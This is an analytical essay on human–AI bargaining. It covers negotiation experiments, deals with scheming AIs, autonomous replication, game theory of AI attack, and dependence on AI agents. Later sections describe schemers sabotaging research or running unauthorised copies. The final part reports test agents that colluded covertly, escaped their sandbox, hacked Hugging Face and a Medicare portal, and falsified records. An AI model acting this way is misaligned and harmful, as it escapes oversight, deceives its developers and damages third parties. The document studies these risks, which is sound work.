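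Working backwards from the last stage gives the theoretical offer. At that stage the first player could keep all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. At the second stage the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, which are also worth 36 to the first player after one delay. The second player would then keep 40 points, worth 16 to that player after the delay. The first player should therefore open by offering 16 points and keep 84.

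Each student played ten rounds and was paid 40 yen a point for one of them, chosen at random. Students earned about 2,300 yen on average, including a 500-yen fee for taking part. A third of the students played against each other, and a third played against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The remaining third also played against GPT-5.4, but under a rule that could pay one participant what the AI had earned against another participant.

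| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, whose earnings might go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers that people accepted | 88.5% | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| Average points for people moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average points for people moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People used more of their leverage against GPT-5.4 than against each other. They offered it less, and it accepted 84% of their opening offers, so the people who moved first earned more. Opening offers fell by about a point a round, presumably because people came to see how strong their position was. GPT-5.4 kept no memory between rounds, so it could not learn this.

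When GPT-5.4 moved first, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. That was far more than the theory predicts, but close to what people offered. Forty points is also the most the second player could gain by refusing, since even all 100 points would be worth only 40 a stage later. The offer could therefore come from a cautious calculation or from a habit of near-even splits. Fu and colleagues never varied how much value each player lost to delay, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have offered less from a stronger position or more from a weaker one.

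GPT-5.4's refusals suggest that it was not calculating very carefully. It turned down 41 opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its own counteroffer, if accepted, would have left it with less than it had just refused. People did the same in all 18 of their refusals when they faced the plain AI. A person may give up points to punish a stingy offer. GPT-5.4 could have been imitating people, or it could have failed to work out how many points it would lose by delaying.

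People who will refuse a low offer even at a loss to themselves have leverage, because a proposer who expects this has to offer more. In the Osaka games, participants accepted 86% of offers below 50, but almost 98% when the AI's earnings might go to another participant. Most commercial agents bargain for somebody, so a company could gain by reminding people that humans benefit from its agent's deals. But suppliers may care less about Walmart's shareholders than students care about one another.

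The researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the rules of the game and did not tune it to win, whereas firms that sell negotiating agents do tune them. Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people acting as retailers bargained with language-model suppliers. Most results resembled those of bargaining between people. The AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

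### A habit of giving way

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied how negotiators reach their results as well as how much they earn. They had 216 Americans trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values, between 10 cents and $1, for the other colours. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could trade them for green ones with a player who valued blue at 90 cents, and both could gain. The players made nine proposals in each game and could always keep their chips instead of trading. Each person received $4 plus their gains from one of two games, for an average total of $12.24.

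The researchers then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were purpose-built programs that estimated the other players' values from the trades those players accepted or refused, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions, Gemini achieved 42–45% and the Bayesian agents 74–80%.

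People and GPT-4o earned almost the same totals but traded differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, and others often turned them down. The language models offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but still earned the most. Asking the language models to draft several proposals and choose the best one made little difference.

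Qian and colleagues suggest that models may have acquired this habit from training on cooperative conversations, and warn that people who recognise it could exploit it. The groups were never mixed, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person could have won from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The habit also may not last. The Bayesian agents, which were far simpler than a language model, didn't have it, and a company could combine the two. Qian and colleagues propose pairing language models with tools that estimate the other side's values.

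### Goals that come from the instructions

The experimenters set the AI's goals in all of these games. The results are therefore a fair guide to agents that bargain for a company or a customer, which also get their goals from instructions, but a much poorer guide to a model with goals of its own. In the plain version of the Osaka game, GPT-5.4's points went to nobody, and it lost nothing when talks failed. An agent that controlled money or computing time would lose some of it after a bad deal, and might therefore attend more closely to its fallback.

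An AI could also change the fallbacks before the talks began, whereas the players in these experiments had to take theirs as given. They could not buy a generator, line up another supplier or threaten to damage what the other side would be left with, and Nash's theory of threats works through such moves. A model that splits 100 points almost evenly in a laboratory could still get most of a real surplus if it had spent the previous year making sure it could do without a deal. The two games with human players also allowed only offers and replies, so they did not test what an AI can gain by persuasion.

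## What AI agents can get without a deal

When an agent bargains for a company, its fallback is the company's, which an accountant could estimate. A misaligned AI with its own goals would fall back on whatever it could achieve by refusing to cooperate or only pretending to. Nobody can measure this fallback directly, so estimates rest mostly on argument and on tests of some skills an AI would need to survive alone.

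### The options of an early schemer

A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and plans strategically to advance them. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 Redwood Research post by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, defines an early schemer as one with at most about a 1% chance of ending the period of rapid AI progress with significant control over the future, either by itself or through a successor that shares its goals.

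In the post's story, a model called CoCo-Q does all of an AI company's software engineering in March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to take power but realises that it couldn't overpower the company, let alone humanity. It finds security holes in its data centre, but none promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. So it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages research that might expose it. In December the company starts using CoCo-R, a misaligned model that can do all of AI research, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q benefits only if the AI that takes over does something for CoCo-Q's goals.

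An early schemer could try to seize power itself by hacking the company's systems, running unauthorised copies of itself or working with spies, but by definition it would almost certainly fail. It could more safely help a later model by deliberately writing insecure code or doing poor safety research. But this works only if the later model takes over and also advances the early model's goals, and there are reasons to doubt each way that could happen.

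Two misaligned models could easily end up with different goals, because many goals are compatible with good performance in training. The later model might still want similar things to the early one, but developers can make this less likely by changing the training data. If the early model cares mainly about itself, an equally selfish successor would not serve its interests.

The later model might instead reward the early one for its help. It would have to be misaligned, win, and then see a reason to reward help it had already received. The two can't agree on terms in advance because the later model doesn't exist yet. The post compares the early model to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful, which has worked for some traitors and not for others.

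The early model might also tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals, but it would probably struggle to do this. Its developers failed to give it the goals they wanted even though they could work openly. The model would have to work in secret, with less feedback on whether its method was succeeding. It may also have had little time to work out what it values, and so not know which goals to pass on.

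This changes once AI systems can do AI research without people. A model that capable would probably also be good at planning a takeover, and fewer people would be watching it. It could also shape its successor more easily, because a model that runs the whole training process has much more influence over its successor than one that only scores the successor's answers during training.

Even a schemer that wants as many resources as possible might take a deal before then. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a later AI takes over, and a one in 50 chance that it would then devote everything to the schemer's goals. Without a deal, the schemer can expect 0.4% of the future's resources. If people offer it 2%, and it thinks it has a 50% chance of being paid, the offer is worth an expected 1%. If its help cuts the risk of takeover to 15%, people can expect about 83% after paying, compared with 80% without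 the deal.

The argument is weakest on how long such deals would be possible. The 1% threshold is a definition rather than an estimate of what any actual model could do, and the post doesn't try to show that early schemers will exist. If AI abilities jump, there may be hardly any time between models too weak to require a deal and models too strong to accept what people can offer.

### Surviving outside the developer's control

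An AI that copied itself onto computers its developer didn't control could keep running if talks failed, because the developer could no longer end it with a single shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls the ability to make copies that can spread across the internet "autonomous replication" and built *RepliBench* to measure it.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks how well models perform a simplified version of self-replication. The component tasks include obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the models' improvement as fast, and Hyperight reports that two leading models succeeded 60%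 of the time.

Those successes came in controlled environments, and it is hard to estimate the chance of a real escape from them. If an escape took five independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. A model that could retry would do better, unless a failed attempt alerted someone. Newer models are probably more capable than the ones AISI tested in 2025. But a copy would also have to keep paying for its computers and avoid notice for as long as it ran, which is harder than getting started.

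An escaped copy would still depend on people for electricity and hardware, but it could bargain better even without being independent. A model that mainly wants to keep running might value even a precarious existence on rented servers, and would then refuse any deal it valued less. Hiding on a few servers would be worth much less to a model that wants to control a large part of the future.

### Why both sides might attack first

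In the early-schemer argument, what an AI does depends on its chances of winning. But its prospects also depend on what it thinks people will do to it, and the law currently lets them do almost anything. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a company may delete or retrain a model it owns whenever it likes. The company has good reason to replace a misaligned model, because one whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to it than one whose goals overlap by 80%. If the model resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company.

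Salib and his co-author, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, turn this into a game. Each side chooses whether to attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI side is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are:

| | AI side attacks | AI side ignores people |
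|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI side 0 |
| **People ignore the AI side** | People 0, AI side 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people expect the AI side to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they expect it to hold back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. They do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI side. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

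Only the order of the figures matters. It comes from assuming that a winner gains resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that two attacks destroy more than one. If people could destroy so much during an AI attack that even a successful surprise attack was worth only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it, and peace could last. If a mutual attack left both sides worse off than surrendering, each would want to attack only if it expected the other to give way.

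Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game could take either form. They use the version in the table, a prisoner's dilemma, partly because it is the hardest to escape. That choice makes the game a good test of a remedy, but weaker evidence for their claim that large-scale conflict is the likely default. They also treat people as a single player, even though they point out that a company that shuts down a misaligned model gets the benefit while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation.

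The game fits only AI systems of "moderate power". People can switch off a low-power system, so it gains nothing by attacking. A high-power system could defeat people with almost no losses and wouldn't need anything from them, so no legal change would affect what it did. A moderate-power system has some chance of winning a conflict but could also lose. An early schemer with a 1% chance of winning would probably count as low-power. The reason to pay it is that it can help prevent a later takeover, whereas a moderate-power system needs a reason not to attempt one itself.

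### Trade as a reason not to attack

A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other wouldn't solve the problem, because a successful attack might leave no courts to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead favour giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs, which would let the two sides trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal that small.

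In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Their argument holds only if the two sides keep trading with no known last round. If both knew which trade was the last, each would do better by attacking then, and each would want to attack before the other did.

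They think a right not to be deleted would work less well. People could still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it better. In one version of the game, the AI gets 1,500 if it obeys and people get 3,500, which together equal the 5,000 a surprise attack is worth. The AI obeys because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999, no such arrangement would work, because people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to stop it rebelling. That would leave them at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People would also always be tempted to withdraw a right that costs them money, whereas trade makes both sides richer.

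Trade is better than attacking only if both sides are patient enough, and Salib and Goldstein leave patience out of their calculation. They suggest that if the two sides valued later payoffs less, peace would just take more trades to become the better choice. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. The loss per trade has to be below 0.06% for peace to be better. A side that trades once a day can therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year, while one that trades once a month can discount it by less than 1% a year.

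People would face the same difficulty if each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last before the AI side stopped needing them and attacked. The gains from trade last only while AI systems find human work or property worth buying. Powell expects wars to start in this situation.

Even if trade is very profitable, attacking remains the best response to an expected attack. Salib and Goldstein accept this but argue that legal rights would help each side expect peace. A public commitment to AI property rights would be evidence that people planned to trade. Some scholars of international relations would doubt that law has much effect on a conflict this serious. Salib and Goldstein reply that the people who would act first, such as company managers, judges and police officers, generally follow the law.

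A more worrying objection is that AI systems with property could use their wealth to become strong enough to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein answer that in their game a moderate-power system without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. They admit that the delay could make the conflict much worse. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from spending money on weapons or political influence. An AI that broke these rules would face a penalty based on how much the violation helped it gain power, not on the harm it had done so far.

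The reply depends on the assumption that conflict is almost certain without property rights. If peace were possible without them, granting them would give a potential opponent more resources for a smaller reduction in risk. Salib and Goldstein would still rather grant rights too early than too late, because they think weak systems would remain easy to control. They concede that the decision could be hard to reverse once AI systems were part of everyday commerce.

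### How much a cautious AI would want

Two AI systems with the same chance of taking over can require very different amounts of resources in return for not trying. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, begins with an AI that values every extra unit of resources equally. If this AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it values the attempt as much as owning half the universe, so people would have to offer it more than half to persuade it not to try.

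The paper proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the paper's main example, the utility of having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The first $100 takes utility from 0 to 0.63, the next $100 takes it to 0.86, and no amount of money takes it above 1. An even chance of owning the universe is therefore worth about 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It accepts the deal if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.5, which means x must be more than about $393. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much.

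More generally, if the AI has a chance p of taking over and a chance q of being paid, the price is 100 × ln(q/(q − p)) dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. An AI that values resources equally wants a share p/q of everything. These formulas give the following minimum prices:

| How likely the AI thinks payment is | 1% chance of takeover, not risk-averse | 1% chance of takeover, risk-averse | 50% chance of takeover, not risk-averse | 50% chance of takeover, risk-averse |
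|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% of everything | $1.01 | 50% of everything | $69 |
| 60% | 1.7% | $1.68 | 83% | $179 |
| 51% | 2% | $1.98 | 98% | $393 |
| 10% | 10% | $10.54 | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

People have to offer any AI more if it doubts they will keep their word, but this doubt is the biggest obstacle to a deal when the AI is strong. An AI with a 1% chance of taking over would accept an offer within people's means even if it thought they would probably break their word. An AI with a 50% chance would refuse any offer unless it thought people were more than 50% likely to keep their word. Risk aversion makes a smaller offer sufficient, but it can't remove that condition.

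The training doesn't have to produce a precise level of risk aversion. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be much less than its work was worth. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous, because an extremely cautious AI might steal $10 it was almost sure to get away with instead of doing honest work for a larger but less certain payment.

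All of this is still a proposal. The paper suggests that companies begin by measuring how risk-averse their models already are, and it warns that the training might have unexpected effects on a model's character. An AI that would accept a small payment from its developer would also accept one from someone else, so a criminal or another misaligned AI might outbid the developer. The paper argues that a cautious AI would distrust such offers, since they might be tests and the bidder might not pay. But the AI could doubt its developer's offers for the same reasons.

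### Why an AI might doubt the promise

Safety tests in made-up situations give models a reason to distrust real offers, and developers control what a model remembers and sees. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* gives the example of a company that promises a model money for evidence that it is misaligned. The model might suspect that the offer is an experiment, and that if it confesses, it will lose its position and never receive the money. Even talking about a deal is risky for the model, because people can learn about its goals from the conversation, while the model forgets the conversation by default.

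People can't always get an AI to accept a deal by raising the offer, because an implausibly generous promise is harder to believe. This is another advantage of cautious AIs, which may accept smaller offers. They would know that a company can easily afford a few hundred dollars, and the company could build a record of paying such sums.

Finnveden's proposals for honest tags and compensation address the same problem. To keep the tag reliable, the company would choose a phrase and block customers from using it in their messages. To make compensation possible, it would save its models and records so investigators could later work out what each model had lost by helping. *Being honest with AIs* adds a rule against staging fake deals. Companies could still test models in other invented situations, but would give up experiments that resemble offers they might later need a model to believe.

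Redwood Research's post on early schemers gives a reason to doubt that deceiving models can replace paying them. Deception good enough to stop an early model from attempting a takeover might still fail to get useful safety work or convincing evidence of misalignment out of it, leaving people no better prepared for a later, more dangerous model. Training models on false facts would also give them a reason to disbelieve true ones.

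AI systems can't enforce contracts themselves, so the post suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent their interests. The company would donate money for a particular model, and the trustees would hold most of it until better tools could show whether the model had kept its side of the deal. The model would then have to trust the foundation more than the company. But existing law isn't designed to bind trustees to an AI's interests, and doing so would probably be difficult, according to the post.

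Immediate payment avoids some of these problems, and it suits tasks such as admitting to misalignment, where people can check the evidence quickly. Alignment research, which aims to make future AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is much harder to check. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying for it later, once people can judge the work. If that takes five years, the $394 offer has to rise to about $633 just to make up for the wait. The model also has to believe that its developer will still exist and will still want to pay when it no longer needs the model's help.

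## What people can get without AI agents

If a deal with the AI side fell through, people would probably do worse than they did when they ran the economy without agents. A programmer who hasn't written code by hand for three years will be slow at first. Some of the staff who used to do the work will have left, and their employers may not have trained replacements. Companies will have rewritten their software and procedures on the assumption that an agent handles certain steps. A company that loses its agents while its rivals keep theirs will also lose customers, a risk that didn't exist before anyone had agents.

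Suppose an economy produces 100 a year before it adopts agents and 110 with them, but would produce only 92 if it gave them up after people's skills had lapsed. Suppose also that the AI side gets nothing without a deal, and that the two sides split the gains from a deal evenly. People then get an amount halfway between 110 and their fallback, which is what they could produce without agents. With a fallback of 100 they get 105, and with a fallback of 92 they get 101. The fall of 8 in their fallback lowers their share by 4, even though the agents are still running and output is still 110.

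In this example, people are still 1 better off than before they adopted agents. If their fallback had dropped to 90, they would have gained nothing, and below 90, adoption would have left them worse off. Under an even split, adoption leaves people worse off whenever it lowers their fallback by more than it raises output. If the AI side had a fallback of its own, a smaller drop would leave people worse off.

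The 92 could also be the average of a year that starts much lower. Without agents, the economy might produce at an annual rate of 80 in the first quarter, 90 in the second, 98 in the third and 100 in the fourth, as people relearn old skills and companies hire. If people couldn't hold out beyond the first quarter, they would be bargaining from 80 rather than 92, and would settle for 95. Their bargaining power therefore depends on how fast they can recover as well as how much they would eventually produce.

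### How many firms depend on AI

Most American firms don't yet use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% did, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a U.S. Census Bureau working paper. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026, and the share was about 22% in July. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because until then the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and it has since asked about use "in any business function" (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

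Those figures count every firm equally, whatever its size. Weighted by employment, the 18% becomes 32%, and among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share using AI was 50–60%. Even so, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. A firm that drafts marketing emails with a chatbot counts as a user, but it could stop without much trouble.

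Agents are spreading fastest in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations. The survey probably overstates adoption across the economy, since nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI.

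Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents said that AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, but the other organisations may still depend on it. Profit measures what a firm gained by adopting AI, which is the step from 100 to 110 in the example. If competitors adopted AI too and prices fell, a firm could gain nothing from adoption and still be unable to serve its customers if the agents stopped.

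Software companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI agents. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged the previous month. That figure is self-reported, and Anthropic sells coding tools. It is also weak evidence of how well Anthropic's engineers would manage without Claude, because someone who reviews code all day may keep much of the skill needed to write it. Among the McKinsey respondents, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Those organisations depend less on software vendors, but they may need agents to maintain what the agents built.

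### Whether people lose the skills

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was used. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

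The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they got it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

This is the right comparison for estimating a fallback, because it compares people without AI to the same people before they ever had it. But other things could have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients, and says its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel,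 which could have a large effect on detection. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found eight cancers after the AI arrived, compared with six before, although these numbers are too small to mean much.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

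Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the loss is temporary, people's fallback would start low and recover, as in the quarterly example. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, so they had little reason to become less attentive. The inexperienced doctors did find more with it, but they were still learning, so gains from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

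Both groups of doctors also kept doing the procedure themselves. An agent that takes over a whole task leaves people with much less practice, and new staff may never learn the task. The colonoscopy studies may therefore understate how much skill people would lose by handing whole tasks to agents.

### What happens when AI suddenly stops

In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing software fell by about half for the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change.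 Italians also turned to tools that get around internet blocks, and Kreitmeir and Raschky think the time spent setting these up probably explains the dip.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months around the same ban. The researchers estimate that losing ChatGPT cut Italian developers' output by 6.4%, with the biggest effect on novices. They report that a later version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study found no significant overall effect in the first few days, and an improvement among less experienced users. The longer window may explain part of the disagreement, but it is hard to see why novices would do better at first and then worse. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers took up fewer new programming languages during the ban, so AI may help people build some skills while others fade.

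The 6.4% compares work with and without ChatGPT, so it may only measure the loss of what ChatGPT had added, which is the drop from 110 to 100 in the example. It doesn't show how far people would fall below where they started. ChatGPT had been available for about four months, so few skills could have lapsed. A ban today would probably hurt programmers more, but there is very little evidence on how much. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went four days without language models, notes that most research is on people who still have access.

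Outages give a rougher idea of what people can get without AI agents. According to Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026), when Claude failed around the world on 2 June 2026, programmers lost their coding assistants, automated customer-support systems stopped sorting requests, and data systems that used a language model to interpret text froze. Thoughtworks is a consultancy that advises companies on such problems, and it describes these effects without measuring the losses. The most quoted number from an earlier outage, in February, comes from a joke about a 90% drop in productivity. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* traces it to a start-up founder who also admitted that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. Another user felt they were forgetting how to code but getting better at planning and design.

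These interruptions were short, and most people could wait. A month-long outage would be a much better test of whether companies could go back to working without AI.

### Whether AI could become too costly to switch off

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that what people can get without AI will keep getting worse. Firms that don't let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors that do, so they adopt it too. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up. Eventually markets and essential infrastructure can't run without it, and people no longer have the skills to take over. The paper compares this dependence to reliance on the power grid, which people couldn't shut off without immense harm. Armies face the same pressure to adopt AI, because one without it would lose to one that had it.

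In the worked example, suppose the AI side demanded terms that left people with 95 of the 110. People would rather switch the agents off if their fallback were 100, but they would accept if it were 92. An AI side that knew their fallback was 92 would have no reason to fear being switched off.

The argument gives no estimate of how fast dependence grows or how expensive the off switch becomes. It also leaves out that people could pay to prevent the loss of skills. They could keep staff who know how to do the work, give them regular practice, maintain older systems as backups and buy from more than one supplier. Suppose this costs 2 a year and keeps the fallback at 98 instead of 92. People would then get 104 from the deal, or 102 after paying for the preparations, compared with 101 if they had done nothing. The bargaining benefit would justify spending up to 3 a year, before counting any protection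 against accidents.

Many of the people needed to do the work without AI agents are still in their jobs. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but only about half that share reported a reduction when the year was over. The share expecting a reduction in 2026 has risen to 39%.

Keeping staff may not be enough to keep their skills, though. The Polish centres already had something like practice days, since the AI was off on some dates, and detection fell on those days. A company that pays for spare staff also has higher costs than rivals that don't, which is the competitive pressure Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every company in an industry to show that it can work without agents for, say, a week, but it would have to do so before the experienced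 staff had left.

Some tasks have cheaper backups. Thoughtworks suggests that a product should revert to ordinary keyword search when its AI search fails, and that companies should check how much their programmers slow down without an AI assistant. It calls running several companies' models side by side worth considering but potentially problematic. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) describes how users reported trouble with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini on 3 September 2026. If the failures had a common cause, or if users of one failed service overloaded the others, a second supplier could be least reliable just when a company needed it.

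Competition between suppliers helps people most in a dispute with a single company, because that company can't charge much more than its rivals for similar agents. It would help much less if people distrusted the agents themselves, for example because several companies' models had turned out to be misaligned in the same way. People would then need staff and systems that could do the work without AI agents.

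## The ability to shut systems down

A threat to turn off an AI system is more believable if people can live without the system, but they also have to be able to turn it off. They must notice a problem, trace it to a particular system, decide to stop that system, have the authority to give the order, reach every running copy, and keep the system off. Different people take these steps. A victim may be the first to notice an attack, while only the developer can identify the model that carried it out. An engineer on night duty may have to decide whether to stop the model, and someone else may own the machines it runs on.

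### Noticing and tracing

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from each other and from the internet. Some of the 898 tasks seem to have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. They also got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

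METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had gained access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It read non-public data and parts of the portal's program files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The dates below come from OpenAI, METR, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian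 parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 18 June |
| The victim notices | By 13 July | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| The victim cuts off access | 13 July | 15 September |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from break-in until OpenAI knew | 9 | Up to 55 |

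Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly but couldn't trace it. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI made the connection because agents had also broken into its own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face recognised. If the agents hadn't broken into OpenAI's systems, tracing the attack would probably have taken longer.

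Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare break-in. OpenAI found it in a review of past agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. About four weeks later, it reported the break-in by emailing a public inbox for security tips, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without that email. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts.

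OpenAI took weeks to find other cases too. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an unreleased model that wrote stray instructions into its own working notes on 18 July, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this on 9 August. METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Somebody eventually found all of these cases, so the delays provide no information about incidents that remain hidden.

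People already depend on AI to investigate AI. Hugging Face used language models to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day as its models helped it review about 50 petabytes of records. METR's investigators had six days on site and some 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small entries that the agents had falsified as experiments.

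### Deciding to stop

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the software store. They took the store offline, rebuilt it, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

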